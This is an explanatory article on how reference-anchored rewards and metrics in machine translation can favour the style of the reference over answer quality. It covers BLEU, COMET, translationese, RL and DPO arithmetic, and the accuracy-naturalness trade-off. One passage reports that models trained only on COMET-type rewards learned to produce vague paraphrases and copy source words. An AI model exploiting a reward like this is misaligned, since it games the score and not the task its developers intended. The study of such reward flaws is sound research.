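# When rewards favour the style of the reference over the quality of the answer

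## References, rewards and the style of translated text

Machine translation systems, chatbots and other programs that write text are hard to score because most requests have many good answers. Human judges can rank those answers, but developers need scores far more often than they can pay people to read. A common shortcut is to measure how closely each output resembles a *reference*, a good answer written in advance by a person or another model. A *reference-anchored reward* is a training or selection score that rises the more an output resembles a reference.

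A reference's word order, phrasing, length and layout could often be different without making the answer better or worse. The features that could change in this way are the *reference style*. When a score measures resemblance to the reference, an output that shares these features can outscore an equally good output that does not. Researchers have studied this most closely in machine translation, partly because the field has relied on such scores for over twenty years and partly because its usual references, human translations, have recognisable patterns.

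*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) describes automated evaluation as a combination of a metric and a reference translation. Most of the effort to improve evaluation has gone into metrics, so this section starts with them.

### How a metric turns resemblance into a number

BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, is the best-known *overlap metric*, a score that counts words or characters shared with the reference. It works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n, the precision p_n is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so an output gains nothing by repeating "the". BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

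$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n\right),\qquad \text{BP}=\min\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Here c is the length of the output, r is the length of the reference, and N is usually 4. Without the penalty, a one-word output could get perfect precision.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example short enough to work out by hand, with the reference "people like foreign cars". The table shows scores for the paper's two candidate outputs with N = 2, which counts only single words and two-word sequences. It also includes a shorter third output, added here to bring in the brevity penalty.

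| Output | Single words matched | Two-word sequences matched | BP | BLEU (N = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people like visiting places abroad | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 | √(0.40 × 0.25) = 0.32 |
| consumers prefer imported cars | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
| people like cars | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | e^(1 − 4/3) = 0.72 | 0.72 × √(1 × 0.50) = 0.51 |

The sentence about travel scores higher than the accurate paraphrase because it opens with the same two words as the reference. The paraphrase scores zero partly because it is scored alone, since a geometric mean is zero if any one precision is zero. BLEU normally pools its counts over a whole test set, and sentence-level variants smooth them. But the paraphrase has the lower precision at both n-gram lengths, so it would still score lower after smoothing.

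Later metrics require a less exact match with the reference. chrF, as Popović (2017) describes it in *CHRF++*, compares runs of up to six characters instead of whole words, and gives recall (how much of the reference the output covers) twice the weight of precision. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word or word piece into a vector that depends on its context, then pairs it with the most similar one in the other sentence, so "imported" can get credit for matching "foreign". COMET, from Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), is a learned metric that uses a neural network to score the output from the source sentence, the output and the reference, and is trained to fit human judgements. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent learned metric, MetricX-25, which accepts the source with a reference or the source alone.

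A metric trained on human judgements can still rely heavily on the reference. Rei and colleagues left the raw source vector out of the input to COMET's final scoring layers, on the intuition that the reference vector carried the most important information. MetricX-25 can score translations with or without a reference, and its developers measured how often it ordered pairs of translations as human raters had. For English to German, it did so 55.5% of the time with a reference and 54.8% without; for Japanese to Chinese, the figures were 57.7% and 56.7%. For English to Spanish, it did very slightly better without one. On these sets, a *reference-free metric*, which computes its score without any reference answer, therefore seems to lose at most about one percentage point of accuracy. It may still favour some styles, because it learned from the scores of raters who had their own stylistic preferences.

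### Translationese

*Translationese* is the set of features that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the same language. Gellerstam (1986) introduced the term to this literature in *Translationese in Swedish novels translated from English*. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) repeats his classic example. English often attaches an adjective to an all-purpose noun, as in "a silly thing happened". A translator can render this literally as *en fånig sak hände*, but *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened") is more idiomatic Swedish. The two versions share only the word *hände*. The literal version conveys the meaning, but constructions like it are more common in Swedish translated from English than in text originally written in Swedish.

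Scholars usually divide these habits into three kinds. *Interference* is the source language's influence on word order, sentence structure and word choice, as in the Swedish example. *Simplification* means plainer syntax and a narrower vocabulary. *Explicitness* means spelling out what the original left implicit, for instance by adding a "therefore" between two sentences.

Scholars disagreed about where these habits come from. In 1993, Mona Baker emphasised effects of the translation process itself, whatever the source language. Her list, as Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020) summarise it in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, also includes a preference for conventional grammar, avoidance of repetition and exaggeration of features typical of the target language. In 1995, Gideon Toury instead emphasised interference from the source language, which would make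 English translated from French and English translated from Finnish look like two different dialects.

Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, tested both ideas on speeches from the European Parliament. They took original English and English translated from five languages, cut it into chunks of roughly 2,000 words, and trained classifiers using only the frequencies of 300 function words ("the", "of", "therefore"), so that the classifiers could not rely on the topic of a speech. The classifiers identified the right source language out of five for 92.7% of chunks, and separated translated from original English with 96.7% accuracy. In a more telling test, a classifier trained to spot translations from one language had to spot translations from another. Among French, Italian and Spanish, its accuracy stayed between 84.5% and 91.5%. When either language was Finnish, accuracy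 mostly fell to around 60%, still above the 50% expected by chance. So Baker and Toury were both right, to degrees that depend on how closely related the source languages are.

Some of the markers of translated text are ordinary words. "Therefore" made up 0.287% of the words in translated speeches and 0.153% in original ones. "Moreover" was more than four times as common in translation, while pronouns were rarer. The extra connectives look like explicitness. The lower rate of pronouns could reflect explicitness, as when a translator writes "the man" for "he", or simplification. Koppel and Ordan leave that question open.

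A classifier that can count words across a 2,000-word text has a large advantage over a person reading one sentence. In *Translationese – a myth or an empirical fact?*, human readers could not readily identify translations. They judged a text by how many expressions peculiar to the target language it contained, which led to both right and wrong guesses. People do better when they see two translations of the same passage side by side. In *Translationese-index*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to translate English passages into Chinese once literally and once idiomatically, and the majority vote of three annotators identified the literal version in 92% of 50 pairs. The pairs were deliberately extreme, so 92% is probably an upper bound for ordinary translations.

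The same team argues for treating translationese as a matter of degree. To compute their index, they fine-tune one small language model on literal translations and another on idiomatic ones, then take the difference between the log-probabilities the two models assign to a new translation. The index correlated moderately with annotators' ratings (0.418) and very weakly with BLEU and COMET. On that evidence, neither standard metric works as a measure of how translated a text sounds.

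Translationese is not in itself an error, because a translation can be adequate without being natural. *Adequacy* is how fully a translation conveys the meaning of its source, and *naturalness* is how much it reads like text originally written in its language. *En fånig sak hände* is adequate but a little unnatural. Machine translations can contain translationese too, and Kunz and colleagues found that smaller language models often assigned a higher probability to a machine translation's stilted Swedish than to a native speaker's idiomatic alternative. The models did so more often when the prompt included the English sentence.

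When a translation like this serves as the reference, an overlap metric cannot separate the translation's accuracy from its style. Freitag and colleagues therefore had linguists reword references as much as they could while keeping the meaning. Some test sets avoid the problem by pairing a translated input with a reference originally written in the target language.

### Comparing, selecting and training

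The harm a biased score does depends on its use. It does the least harm when it is used to compare finished systems, because favouring a style may make the ranking wrong but doesn't change the systems.

Developers may also use scores for selection, either by generating several outputs and keeping the one with the best score or by doing the same with several designs. According to Freitag and colleagues, most decisions about model architecture, training settings and data filtering in machine translation rely on automated scores, at a pace that human evaluation could not match. Over many such decisions, a small bias in the scores towards one style can affect which outputs and designs developers keep.

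With reinforcement learning the score changes the system directly. The model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, applied this to translation between English and Chinese. For each source sentence the model writes eight attempts. The algorithm converts each reward r_i into an advantage,

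$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

and then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Dividing by the standard deviation has a consequence that is easy to miss. If all eight attempts are equally accurate, whatever differences remain in the reward, including purely stylistic ones, get stretched to full size and drive the update.

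Feng and colleagues trained the same models with three different rewards: BLEU, the reference-free metric COMETKiwi, and the sum of the two, each combined with a format check. Their 3-billion-parameter model started with a BLEU score of 15.9 for English to Chinese. Training on BLEU raised this to 33.7, while training on COMETKiwi raised it to only 24.3. The COMETKiwi-trained model scored higher on COMETKiwi, at 69.8 against 60.6. On a third metric, XCOMET, which was not used as a reward, the untrained model scored 67.1, the BLEU-trained model 65.7 and the COMETKiwi-trained model 76.9. XCOMET is closely related to COMETKiwi, so the comparison is not neutral. Even so, training on BLEU more than doubled the model's BLEU score without improving its score on a metric that is supposed to track human judgements of quality.

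### Demonstrations, preference pairs and DPO

Developers also train AI assistants on example answers and on comparisons between answers. A *demonstration* is an example answer for a model to imitate, and ordinary fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce that answer word for word. A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer.

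A *reward model* learns from such pairs to score single answers. For a prompt x with chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to maximise its score, usually minus a penalty, weighted by β, for differing from the model it started as. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it learned from.

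*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the model that maximises the penalised reward is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly:

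$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,s(y_w)-\beta\,s(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The expectation 𝔼 is an average over the preference pairs, π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the starting model. So s(y) is how much training has raised or lowered the log-probability of answer y. Papers call π_ref the "reference model", but it is unrelated to a reference answer.

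At the start the two models are identical, so s is zero for both answers and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer while halving that of the rejected one. The bracket becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight in each update. The formula has no term for why the chosen answer won. If chosen answers also tend to be longer or more formal, a model trained with DPO can learn length and formality along with whatever made those answers better.

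## How a similarity reward can pay for style

Like the DPO loss, a similarity score doesn't measure quality and style separately. But before training, a developer can use simple arithmetic to work out which is likely to decide the ranking.

### Quality plus style match

Suppose a reward combines the quality q of an output with s, how closely its style matches the reference, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

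$$R = 0.6\,q + 0.4\,s$$

The weights are invented, and real scores rarely split this neatly. The table applies the formula to four made-up outputs from a weak model (A to D) and four from a strong one (E to H).

| Output | Quality | Style match | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.320 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.480 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.520 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.680 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.860 |
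| F | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.792 |
| G | 0.94 | 0.4 | 0.724 |
| H | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.656 |

The reward ranks the weak model's outputs by quality, but ranks the strong model's in the reverse order. The weights are the same, but the outputs vary by different amounts in quality and style. Among A to D, quality varies by 0.6, which changes the reward by 0.36, while style varies by 0.2, which changes it by 0.08. Among E to H, the variation in quality changes the reward by only 0.036, while the variation in style changes it by 0.24. With these weights, a worse output gets a higher reward whenever its advantage in style match is more than one and a half times its deficit in quality.

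The example is a little unfair because E to H also differ more in style than A to D do. If E to H had the style scores of A to D, their rewards would be 0.740, 0.792, 0.724 and 0.776. F would rank first and H, the best output, second. So smaller gaps in quality are enough on their own to make the ranking wrong.

Style matters more to a similarity reward as models improve, because once most outputs are accurate, they differ little in quality but can still vary widely in style. Training on the reward may also reduce this variation by pulling every output towards the reference style, but by then the model has already learned that style.

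Scaling rewards by the group's standard deviation, as Feng and colleagues' algorithm does, makes the problem worse. With this scaling, output E in the table gets an advantage of +1.34 and output H gets −1.34. Output A is far worse than H but gets −1.41, so training would discourage the two almost equally. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) describes the same effect for small differences in length.

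Even without the scaling, the penalised reward described earlier would still favour the closer style match, because the factor exp(R/β) raises its odds. If two answers are equal in quality but their style match differs by 0.2, their rewards differ by 0.08. This shifts the odds towards the closer match by a factor of 2.2 when β is 0.1, and by a factor of about 55 when β is 0.02.

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an additive reward for a family of open translation models. It combines two reference-free quality metrics, chrF against machine-written references, a language model's ratings of naturalness and a general-purpose reward model. Google doubled the chrF scores to put them on roughly the same scale as the rest. But parts on similar scales can still differ greatly in influence, which depends on how much each part varies among outputs for the same source. A developer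 can check this by sampling several outputs per prompt from the current model, then multiplying each part's standard deviation within a prompt by its weight. For A to D this gives 0.134 for quality and 0.028 for style, and for E to H it gives 0.013 and 0.089. The result can change as the model improves, so the check is worth repeating during training.

### Why the commonest wording wins

The sum above takes style match as given. Averaging the reward over all the references a developer might have collected shows which style it favours. Suppose 40% of translators would render a sentence with the same literal wording, and the other 60% would divide evenly among four natural wordings. The reward is 1 for matching the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The literal wording then gets an average reward of 0.40 and each natural wording gets 0.15, even though most translators would choose a natural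 one.

A model that varied its wording in the same proportions as the translators would get an average reward of 0.40² + 4 × 0.15² = 0.25. Always giving the literal version would raise that to 0.40. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same translations, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the translators' proportions. The exact-match reward instead favours using the literal version every time, although the translators used it only 40% of the time.

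Most metrics give partial credit, which can change which wording scores highest. Suppose 40% of references use a literal wording and 15% use each of four natural ones. If the literal wording has a similarity of 0.2 to each natural one, and the natural wordings have a similarity of t to each other, the literal wording scores an average of 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.52. Each natural wording scores 0.15 + 0.45t + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.23 + 0.45t, which is higher if t is above about 0.64. A metric with partial credit therefore favours the wording with the highest average similarity to the references, which need not be the most common one. Literal translations probably still have an advantage, because translators who follow the source sentence closely tend to choose the same words, while freer translators have more room to differ.

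Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding shows what this kind of averaging does in practice. The system samples many translations of a sentence, scores each for similarity to the others and keeps the one with the highest average. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested it with the overlap metrics BLEU, chrF and METEOR. The chosen translations used common words too often, though less so than those from beam search, the standard search for the most probable translation. Their explanation is that a rare word appears in few samples, so a translation containing it resembles few of the others.

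The choice of metric also affected length. In translation from Azerbaijani to English, the references averaged 15.5 tokens (words or word pieces). Translations chosen by a version of BLEU averaged 14.4, those chosen by chrF with its usual emphasis on recall averaged 15.9, and those chosen by a chrF variant that emphasises precision averaged 13.0. Müller and Sennrich tried to cancel the bias by making the similarity score symmetric, but the translations were still shorter than the references. The metrics compared translations with the model's own samples rather than with human references, so the experiment shows the effect of averaging a similarity score rather than the effect of any translator's habits.

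Human preferences can also favour conventional wording. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which annotators tended to prefer answers that had a higher probability under a model not trained on preferences, even among answers matched for correctness. A reward model that predicted those annotators' choices perfectly would still favour conventional wording. Ensembling, which averages the predictions of several models, may also make wording more conventional.

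### The reference as a ceiling

With a single reference, a similarity score is highest for an exact copy. If the reference is the stilted Swedish sentence *en fånig sak hände*, a copy of it gets a BLEU score of 1. With N = 2, the more idiomatic *något fånigt hände* gets 0, because the two sentences share no two-word sequence. An output that corrected a factual mistake in the reference would also lose points for differing from it.

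A similarity reward does little harm while the model is much worse than the reference, because moving closer to a good answer usually means improving. That is one reason reference answers can still improve training. The reward becomes harmful when the model can do better than the reference, because it then pulls the model back towards the reference.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, tried to avoid this ceiling in image captioning. They argue that a reward for imitation is highest when the model reproduces the reference caption, and they use the reference as partial evidence instead. An AI judge looks for facts that the reference mentions and the new caption leaves out, and for claims on which the two conflict. It then checks each against the image, and goes by the image if it contradicts the reference.

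Their mathematical model treats the reference as a random sample of the facts in the image. If an image contains ten facts and the reference mentions three, a caption with c correct facts covers all three with probability

$$\frac{c}{10}\cdot\frac{c-1}{9}\cdot\frac{c-2}{8}$$

That is 8% for five correct facts, 47% for eight and 100% for ten. With a reference that mentions only one fact, the figures are 50%, 80% and 100%. A reference with fewer facts gives a weaker signal, but the best caption is still the one that includes every fact.

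The result depends on the sampling assumption. People who write captions tend to mention the same prominent things, and a fact that no reference mentions adds nothing to the completeness score. Still, an extra correct fact doesn't lower the score as it would under BLEU. In the experiments, training raised the factuality score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 76.3 to 81.5 on the CapMAS captioning benchmark. Lu and colleagues then used the trained model to write new references and retrained from the same starting point, which gave a score of 86.4. The reward is a fairly rough guide to human preferences, agreeing with them on 61.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

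### The accuracy-naturalness trade-off

A better reference would reduce these problems, but some conflict between accuracy and naturalness may remain however good the reference is. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) adapt a result about image reconstruction to try to prove that some conflict does remain.

They start with a distortion Δ(x, yʳ, yᶜ), which measures how far a candidate translation yᶜ falls short of the meaning of the source x and the reference yʳ. It must have a lower bound and be lowest when the candidate equals the reference. They also take it to be lowest when the candidate means the same as the reference. A translation system Q assigns a probability to each possible output given each source, and its accuracy is minus its average distortion.

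Naturalness depends on the system's outputs as a whole. Let Q_y be the distribution of its outputs across all sources, and R_y a distribution of text written in the target language. Naturalness is −D(Q_y, R_y), where D is a statistical distance that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. No observer could reliably distinguish a perfectly natural system's outputs from ordinary text in that language. A system could be perfectly natural but useless if it ignored its input and printed random newspaper sentences.

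The trade-off curve gives the highest accuracy that any system can reach with naturalness of at least N:

$$A(N)=\max_{Q}\,\{-\Delta(Q)\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad -D(Q_y,R_y)\ge N$$

The theorem is that A(N) never rises as N rises, and that A(N) is concave if D is convex in its first argument. The first part holds because a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from, and the best of fewer systems cannot be better. The proof of the second part combines two systems on the curve into a third that picks one of them at random for each sentence. Its accuracy is the average of theirs, and convexity makes its naturalness at least the average of theirs, so the curve never falls below the straight line joining them. Each further equal gain in naturalness therefore lowers accuracy by at least as much as the last.

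A flat line would also satisfy the theorem, so the theorem alone doesn't prove that a trade-off exists. To argue that one does, Flamich and colleagues take a system that maximises accuracy and ask when its outputs would match R_y exactly. They insist that R_y should not depend on the parallel data (the paired source texts and translations), because what counts as natural German should not change when the source language does. If R_y is independent of that data, an exact match would be a coincidence.

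Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses the fact that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. They also cite Japanese honorifics, because a complete English translation would have to spell out the social relation between the speakers. They concede that they know of no metric that checks for distinctions this fine. In a longer passage, a "she" in the next sentence would often make the teacher's gender clear.

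### How far the assumptions hold

Judging naturalness against independent text makes sense because it stops translators' habits from setting the standard. But it also makes a mismatch almost certain for reasons unrelated to style. Japanese news translated into German mentions different people and places from news written in Germany. An observer could tell the two collections apart by topic even if every sentence were flawless, and a strict statistical distance would count that difference as unnaturalness. Koppel and Ordan's function-word classifiers avoided this problem.

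The argument also covers only one accuracy-maximising system at a time. If every wording with the right meaning scored full marks, many systems would tie for the highest accuracy, and a developer could choose the most natural of them. The remaining trade-off might be small. Flamich and colleagues say that the argument gives no estimate of the trade-off's size, and they expect it to be mild for closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan.

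They also prove a version in which R_y is the distribution of the human translations themselves. If a source can have more than one translation, no metric can have an optimum that reproduces the translators' distribution both for the given data and for every slightly different dataset. In the exact-match example above, the optimum doesn't reproduce that distribution, because the system with the highest reward always uses the literal wording, while translators used it 40% of the time. So the conclusion doesn't require independent text, though using it simplifies the argument.

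The other assumption is that an accuracy metric is any score that compares the output with a reference translation, the source or both. Flamich and colleagues therefore include reference-free metrics such as COMETKiwi, so the theorem still applies without a reference. Dropping the reference does remove the direct reward for copying its wording. That reward is a separate problem from the one in the "Lehrerin" example, where conveying real information makes the translation less natural. Many learned metrics were also trained on human ratings that partly reflect fluency, so calling them accuracy metrics is partly a matter of definition. In the paper's comparisons, learned metrics kept rising with human fluency ratings for longer than overlap metrics did, which suggests a milder trade-off.

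Dropping the reference has its own risks. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that training only on COMET-type metrics produced vague paraphrases and copied source words, while BLEU fell quickly. Adding BLEU to the reward stopped this. The fall in BLEU is by itself weak evidence that the translations got worse, because BLEU would also fall if they became freer and better. But copying source words is clearly a failure, and a reference in the target language helps to penalise it.

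### The 1,024-candidate experiment and the WMT24 systems

Nobody can compute A(N) exactly, since that would mean searching every possible translation system. Flamich and colleagues approximated it with English-to-German data from WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual conference that runs shared tests of translation systems. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 candidate translations of each source sentence. They measured accuracy with chrF or COMET, and naturalness with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, counting text as more natural when Gemma gave it a higher probability per token. For comparison, they also ran Gemma on 20,000 entries of German news text. They then tried many weightings of accuracy against naturalness. For each weighting, they picked the candidate with the best weighted sum for every source sentence and averaged the results.

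The resulting curves fell and were concave, as the theorem predicts. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because choosing by a weighted sum always gives a curve of that shape unless the same candidates are best on both scores. The experiment does show that the candidates that were best on one score often weren't best on the other. The curves are also too optimistic, as the paper's appendix explains, because the best candidate was chosen separately for each sentence after the scores were known.

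Predictability is also an imperfect measure of naturalness. The appendix shows that average log-probability under a language model rewards low variety as well as closeness to natural text, so a system can again score well by always using the most predictable phrasing.

All the systems submitted to WMT24 fell below the estimated curve, and those that human judges rated highest were closer to it. Flamich and colleagues then replaced the automatic scores with human ratings based on Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional annotators mark each error and give it a category and a severity, so adequacy and fluency errors can be added up separately. Adequacy and fluency improved together among weaker systems, but among the strongest, the more adequate systems tended to be less fluent, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese.

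Flamich and colleagues' main example is the system from the translation company Unbabel. It led on automatic metrics, but human judges preferred other systems. Its ratings were strong for adequacy and weaker for fluency, and they attribute this to its developers having optimised it for COMET. That fits the theory, but comparing finished systems can't separate the effect of the metric from other differences between them.

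### Why accuracy and fluency seem to rise together

Researchers had long reported that accuracy and fluency are so strongly correlated that annotators struggle to tell them apart. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson’s Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, explain how the two can be correlated and still trade off against each other. Simpson's paradox occurs when a relationship reverses after data from several groups are pooled. Most translations of easy sentences are both accurate and fluent, while translations of hard sentences tend to be worse on both counts. Accuracy and fluency therefore rise together across a whole corpus, even if the more accurate translations of any one sentence tend to be less fluent.

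One of their examples is "I issued you a refund of the book", with ratings out of 25 derived from MQM:

| German translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus | 25.0 | 23.0 |

"Gab" means "gave", which is less exact than "issued". "Stellte ... aus" is exact, but its tense mostly belongs to formal writing.

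Lim and colleagues also give a reason to expect this among good translations. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a translation y given a source x is proportional to p(x|y) × p(y). Here p(x|y) stands for accuracy, because it is high if the source could be recovered from the translation, and p(y) stands for fluency, because it is high if the translation is ordinary text in the target language. The product is almost constant across near-best translations, so among them a higher value of one factor means a lower value of the other.

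They tested this on two collections of human translations and one of machine translations, estimating the probabilities with a translation model. The two factors were negatively correlated for most source segments, but across each whole corpus the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.69. Human ratings of the machine translations showed a similar pattern, with mostly negative correlations within segments and a correlation of 0.39 overall. For the rated human translations, the overall correlation was close to zero.

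The model's probabilities are a poor guide to which segments have the strongest trade-off. Segments with a strong trade-off according to the model were no more likely to have one in human ratings. The probabilities also depend on length, since a longer segment has a lower probability even if it is idiomatic. The human ratings are better evidence that the trade-off is real.

The same reasoning applies to the WMT24 systems. If the strongest ones have similar total scores, adequacy and fluency will tend to be negatively correlated among them simply because the two add up to the total. This selection could explain some of the pattern that Flamich and colleagues found.

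For a reward, the relationship within a sentence is the one that matters, because the kind of reinforcement learning Feng and colleagues used compares several outputs for the same source. A metric that tracks both qualities well across a corpus can still favour the wrong output within such a group.

### How metric rankings lean towards adequacy

Developers often choose as a reward the metric that agrees best with human judges. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such comparisons of metrics themselves favour adequacy or fluency. In human MQM scores from five WMT test sets from 2023 and 2024, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent in 26% to 33% of system pairs, so no single score could agree with both rankings.

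The total human score is roughly the sum of the adequacy and fluency scores. As with quality and style match, the part that varies more has more influence on the ranking. The variance between systems averaged 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. The total score ordered 96% of system pairs the same way as adequacy did, and 76% the same way as fluency. A metric that tracks adequacy closely therefore tends to look better in these comparisons than one that tracks fluency.

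The table shows how often several scores matched the adequacy ranking when adequacy and fluency disagreed, and how often they got the order right when the two agreed.

| Score | Matched adequacy when the two disagreed | Right when the two agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Total human score | 86% | 100% |
| COMETKiwi (XXL) | 78% | 92% |
| BLEU | 71% | 74% |
| chrF | 71% | 76% |
| COMET-22 | 67% | 90% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% | 94% |
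| Gemma 3 4B, predictability only | 38% | 81% |

All the translation metrics lean towards adequacy, though less than the total human score does. Whether that is a fault depends on what the metric is used for, and Shayegh and colleagues take no position on the right balance. A legal translator may want a metric that favours adequacy, but it may be of little help to a developer whose system is already accurate and now needs to fix awkward phrasing.

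The lean may arise because annotators penalise adequacy errors more heavily, or because the systems in the test happen to differ more in adequacy. To reduce the effect of the choice of systems, Shayegh and colleagues built artificial ones from the existing translations. The first had the most adequate translation of every segment, the second had the second most adequate, and so on. They built another set in the same way for fluency. Some metrics changed rank as a result. With the original systems, COMETKiwi XXL ordered 88.9% of pairs correctly and the team's own version of MetricX ordered 86.2% correctly. With the artificial systems, MetricX scored 83.3% and COMETKiwi XXL 80.5%.

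Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, criticise that method, which Shayegh had helped to develop. No real system gives the best available translation every time, and they found that the artificial systems distorted the comparison. They also give up the aim of removing bias, because nobody knows what a representative set of systems would look like. They keep the real systems but weight some more heavily than others, staying as close to equal weights as they can while reaching a chosen balance between the variance in adequacy and in fluency. This reweighting can't change the balance much if few systems in the data differ mainly in fluency.

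The balance mattered more in some datasets than in others. Versions of MetricX and xCOMET swapped ranks as it shifted for Chinese to English in 2023, but their order stayed largely the same for English to German in 2024. To choose a balance, Shayegh and Kazemi suggest writing a few pairs of translations in which one is slightly more adequate and the other slightly more fluent, then deciding which is better for the intended use. They suggest adjusting the weights until the comparison favours metrics that agree with those decisions.

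## Testing on source-original and target-original text

The effect of style on a metric's scores also depends on which side of each test pair was written first. In *source-original* text, an author wrote the source sentence and a translator produced the reference from it. In *target-original* text, an author wrote the reference and a translator produced the source sentence from it.

| | Source-original | Target-original |
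|---|---|---|
| Input | Natural | Translated |
| Reference | Translated | Natural |
| Style an overlap metric favours | Translators' habits | Natural target-language text |
| Human ratings of machine translations | Usually lower | Usually higher, because translated input tends to be easier |

Many papers call source-original text "forward" or "direct" and target-original text "reverse".

Until 2018, WMT's test sets mixed source-original and target-original text about equally. The 2017 Chinese-English set, for instance, had about 1,000 sentences from Chinese news and 1,000 from English news, each with a human translation into the other language. The organisers used all of them to test translation in both directions. Zhang and Toral (2019) point out in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* that this halved the cost of making test sets. But it also meant that half of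 the inputs in each direction were translations.

### Finding out which side came first

WMT labelled each document in these test sets with its original language. Training data seldom has such labels. Transcripts of the European Parliament are an exception, since many of them record the speaker's language.

If the data doesn't label which side is the original, a developer can check a sample by hand. *Original or Translated?* (2022), a paper on predicting translation quality, did this for 100 sentence pairs from each part of WMT's English-Chinese training data, using the names in the text and its style as clues. Most pairs had a recognisable direction, but official United Nations documents did not. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) notes that sometimes neither side is original, because both are translations from a third language.

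Classifiers can label more text, but they are unreliable on single sentences. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a French-to-English model to predict the original language of each input as well as translate it. On human-made test sets, its overall accuracy was 69%. It correctly identified 89% of the original French but mislabelled 51% of the French translated from English as original. Koppel and Ordan's classifiers did far better with 2,000-word chunks, so it makes sense to label whole documents where possible. A classifier may also be relying on topic rather than signs of translation.

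### The 2017 human-parity claim

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) reported that a Microsoft system had matched human translators on WMT's 2017 test set. The paper defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores that human raters gave to the machine's translations and to human translations.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, suspected that the English-original half had helped the machine. They asked two professional translators and three bilingual researchers to rank translations of 503 of the sentences by Microsoft's system, Google Translate and a human. The evaluators saw the sentences in document order, with the neighbouring sentences visible. On Chinese-original text, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20, a significant difference. On English-original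 text, Microsoft's system scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

Microsoft's own ratings showed a similar pattern. On a 100-point scale, the human translation led by about 5 points on Chinese-original text and had no lead on the rest. Microsoft's system scored more than 6 points higher on the rest than on the Chinese-original text, and Google's scored more than 10 points higher, while the human translation's score barely changed.

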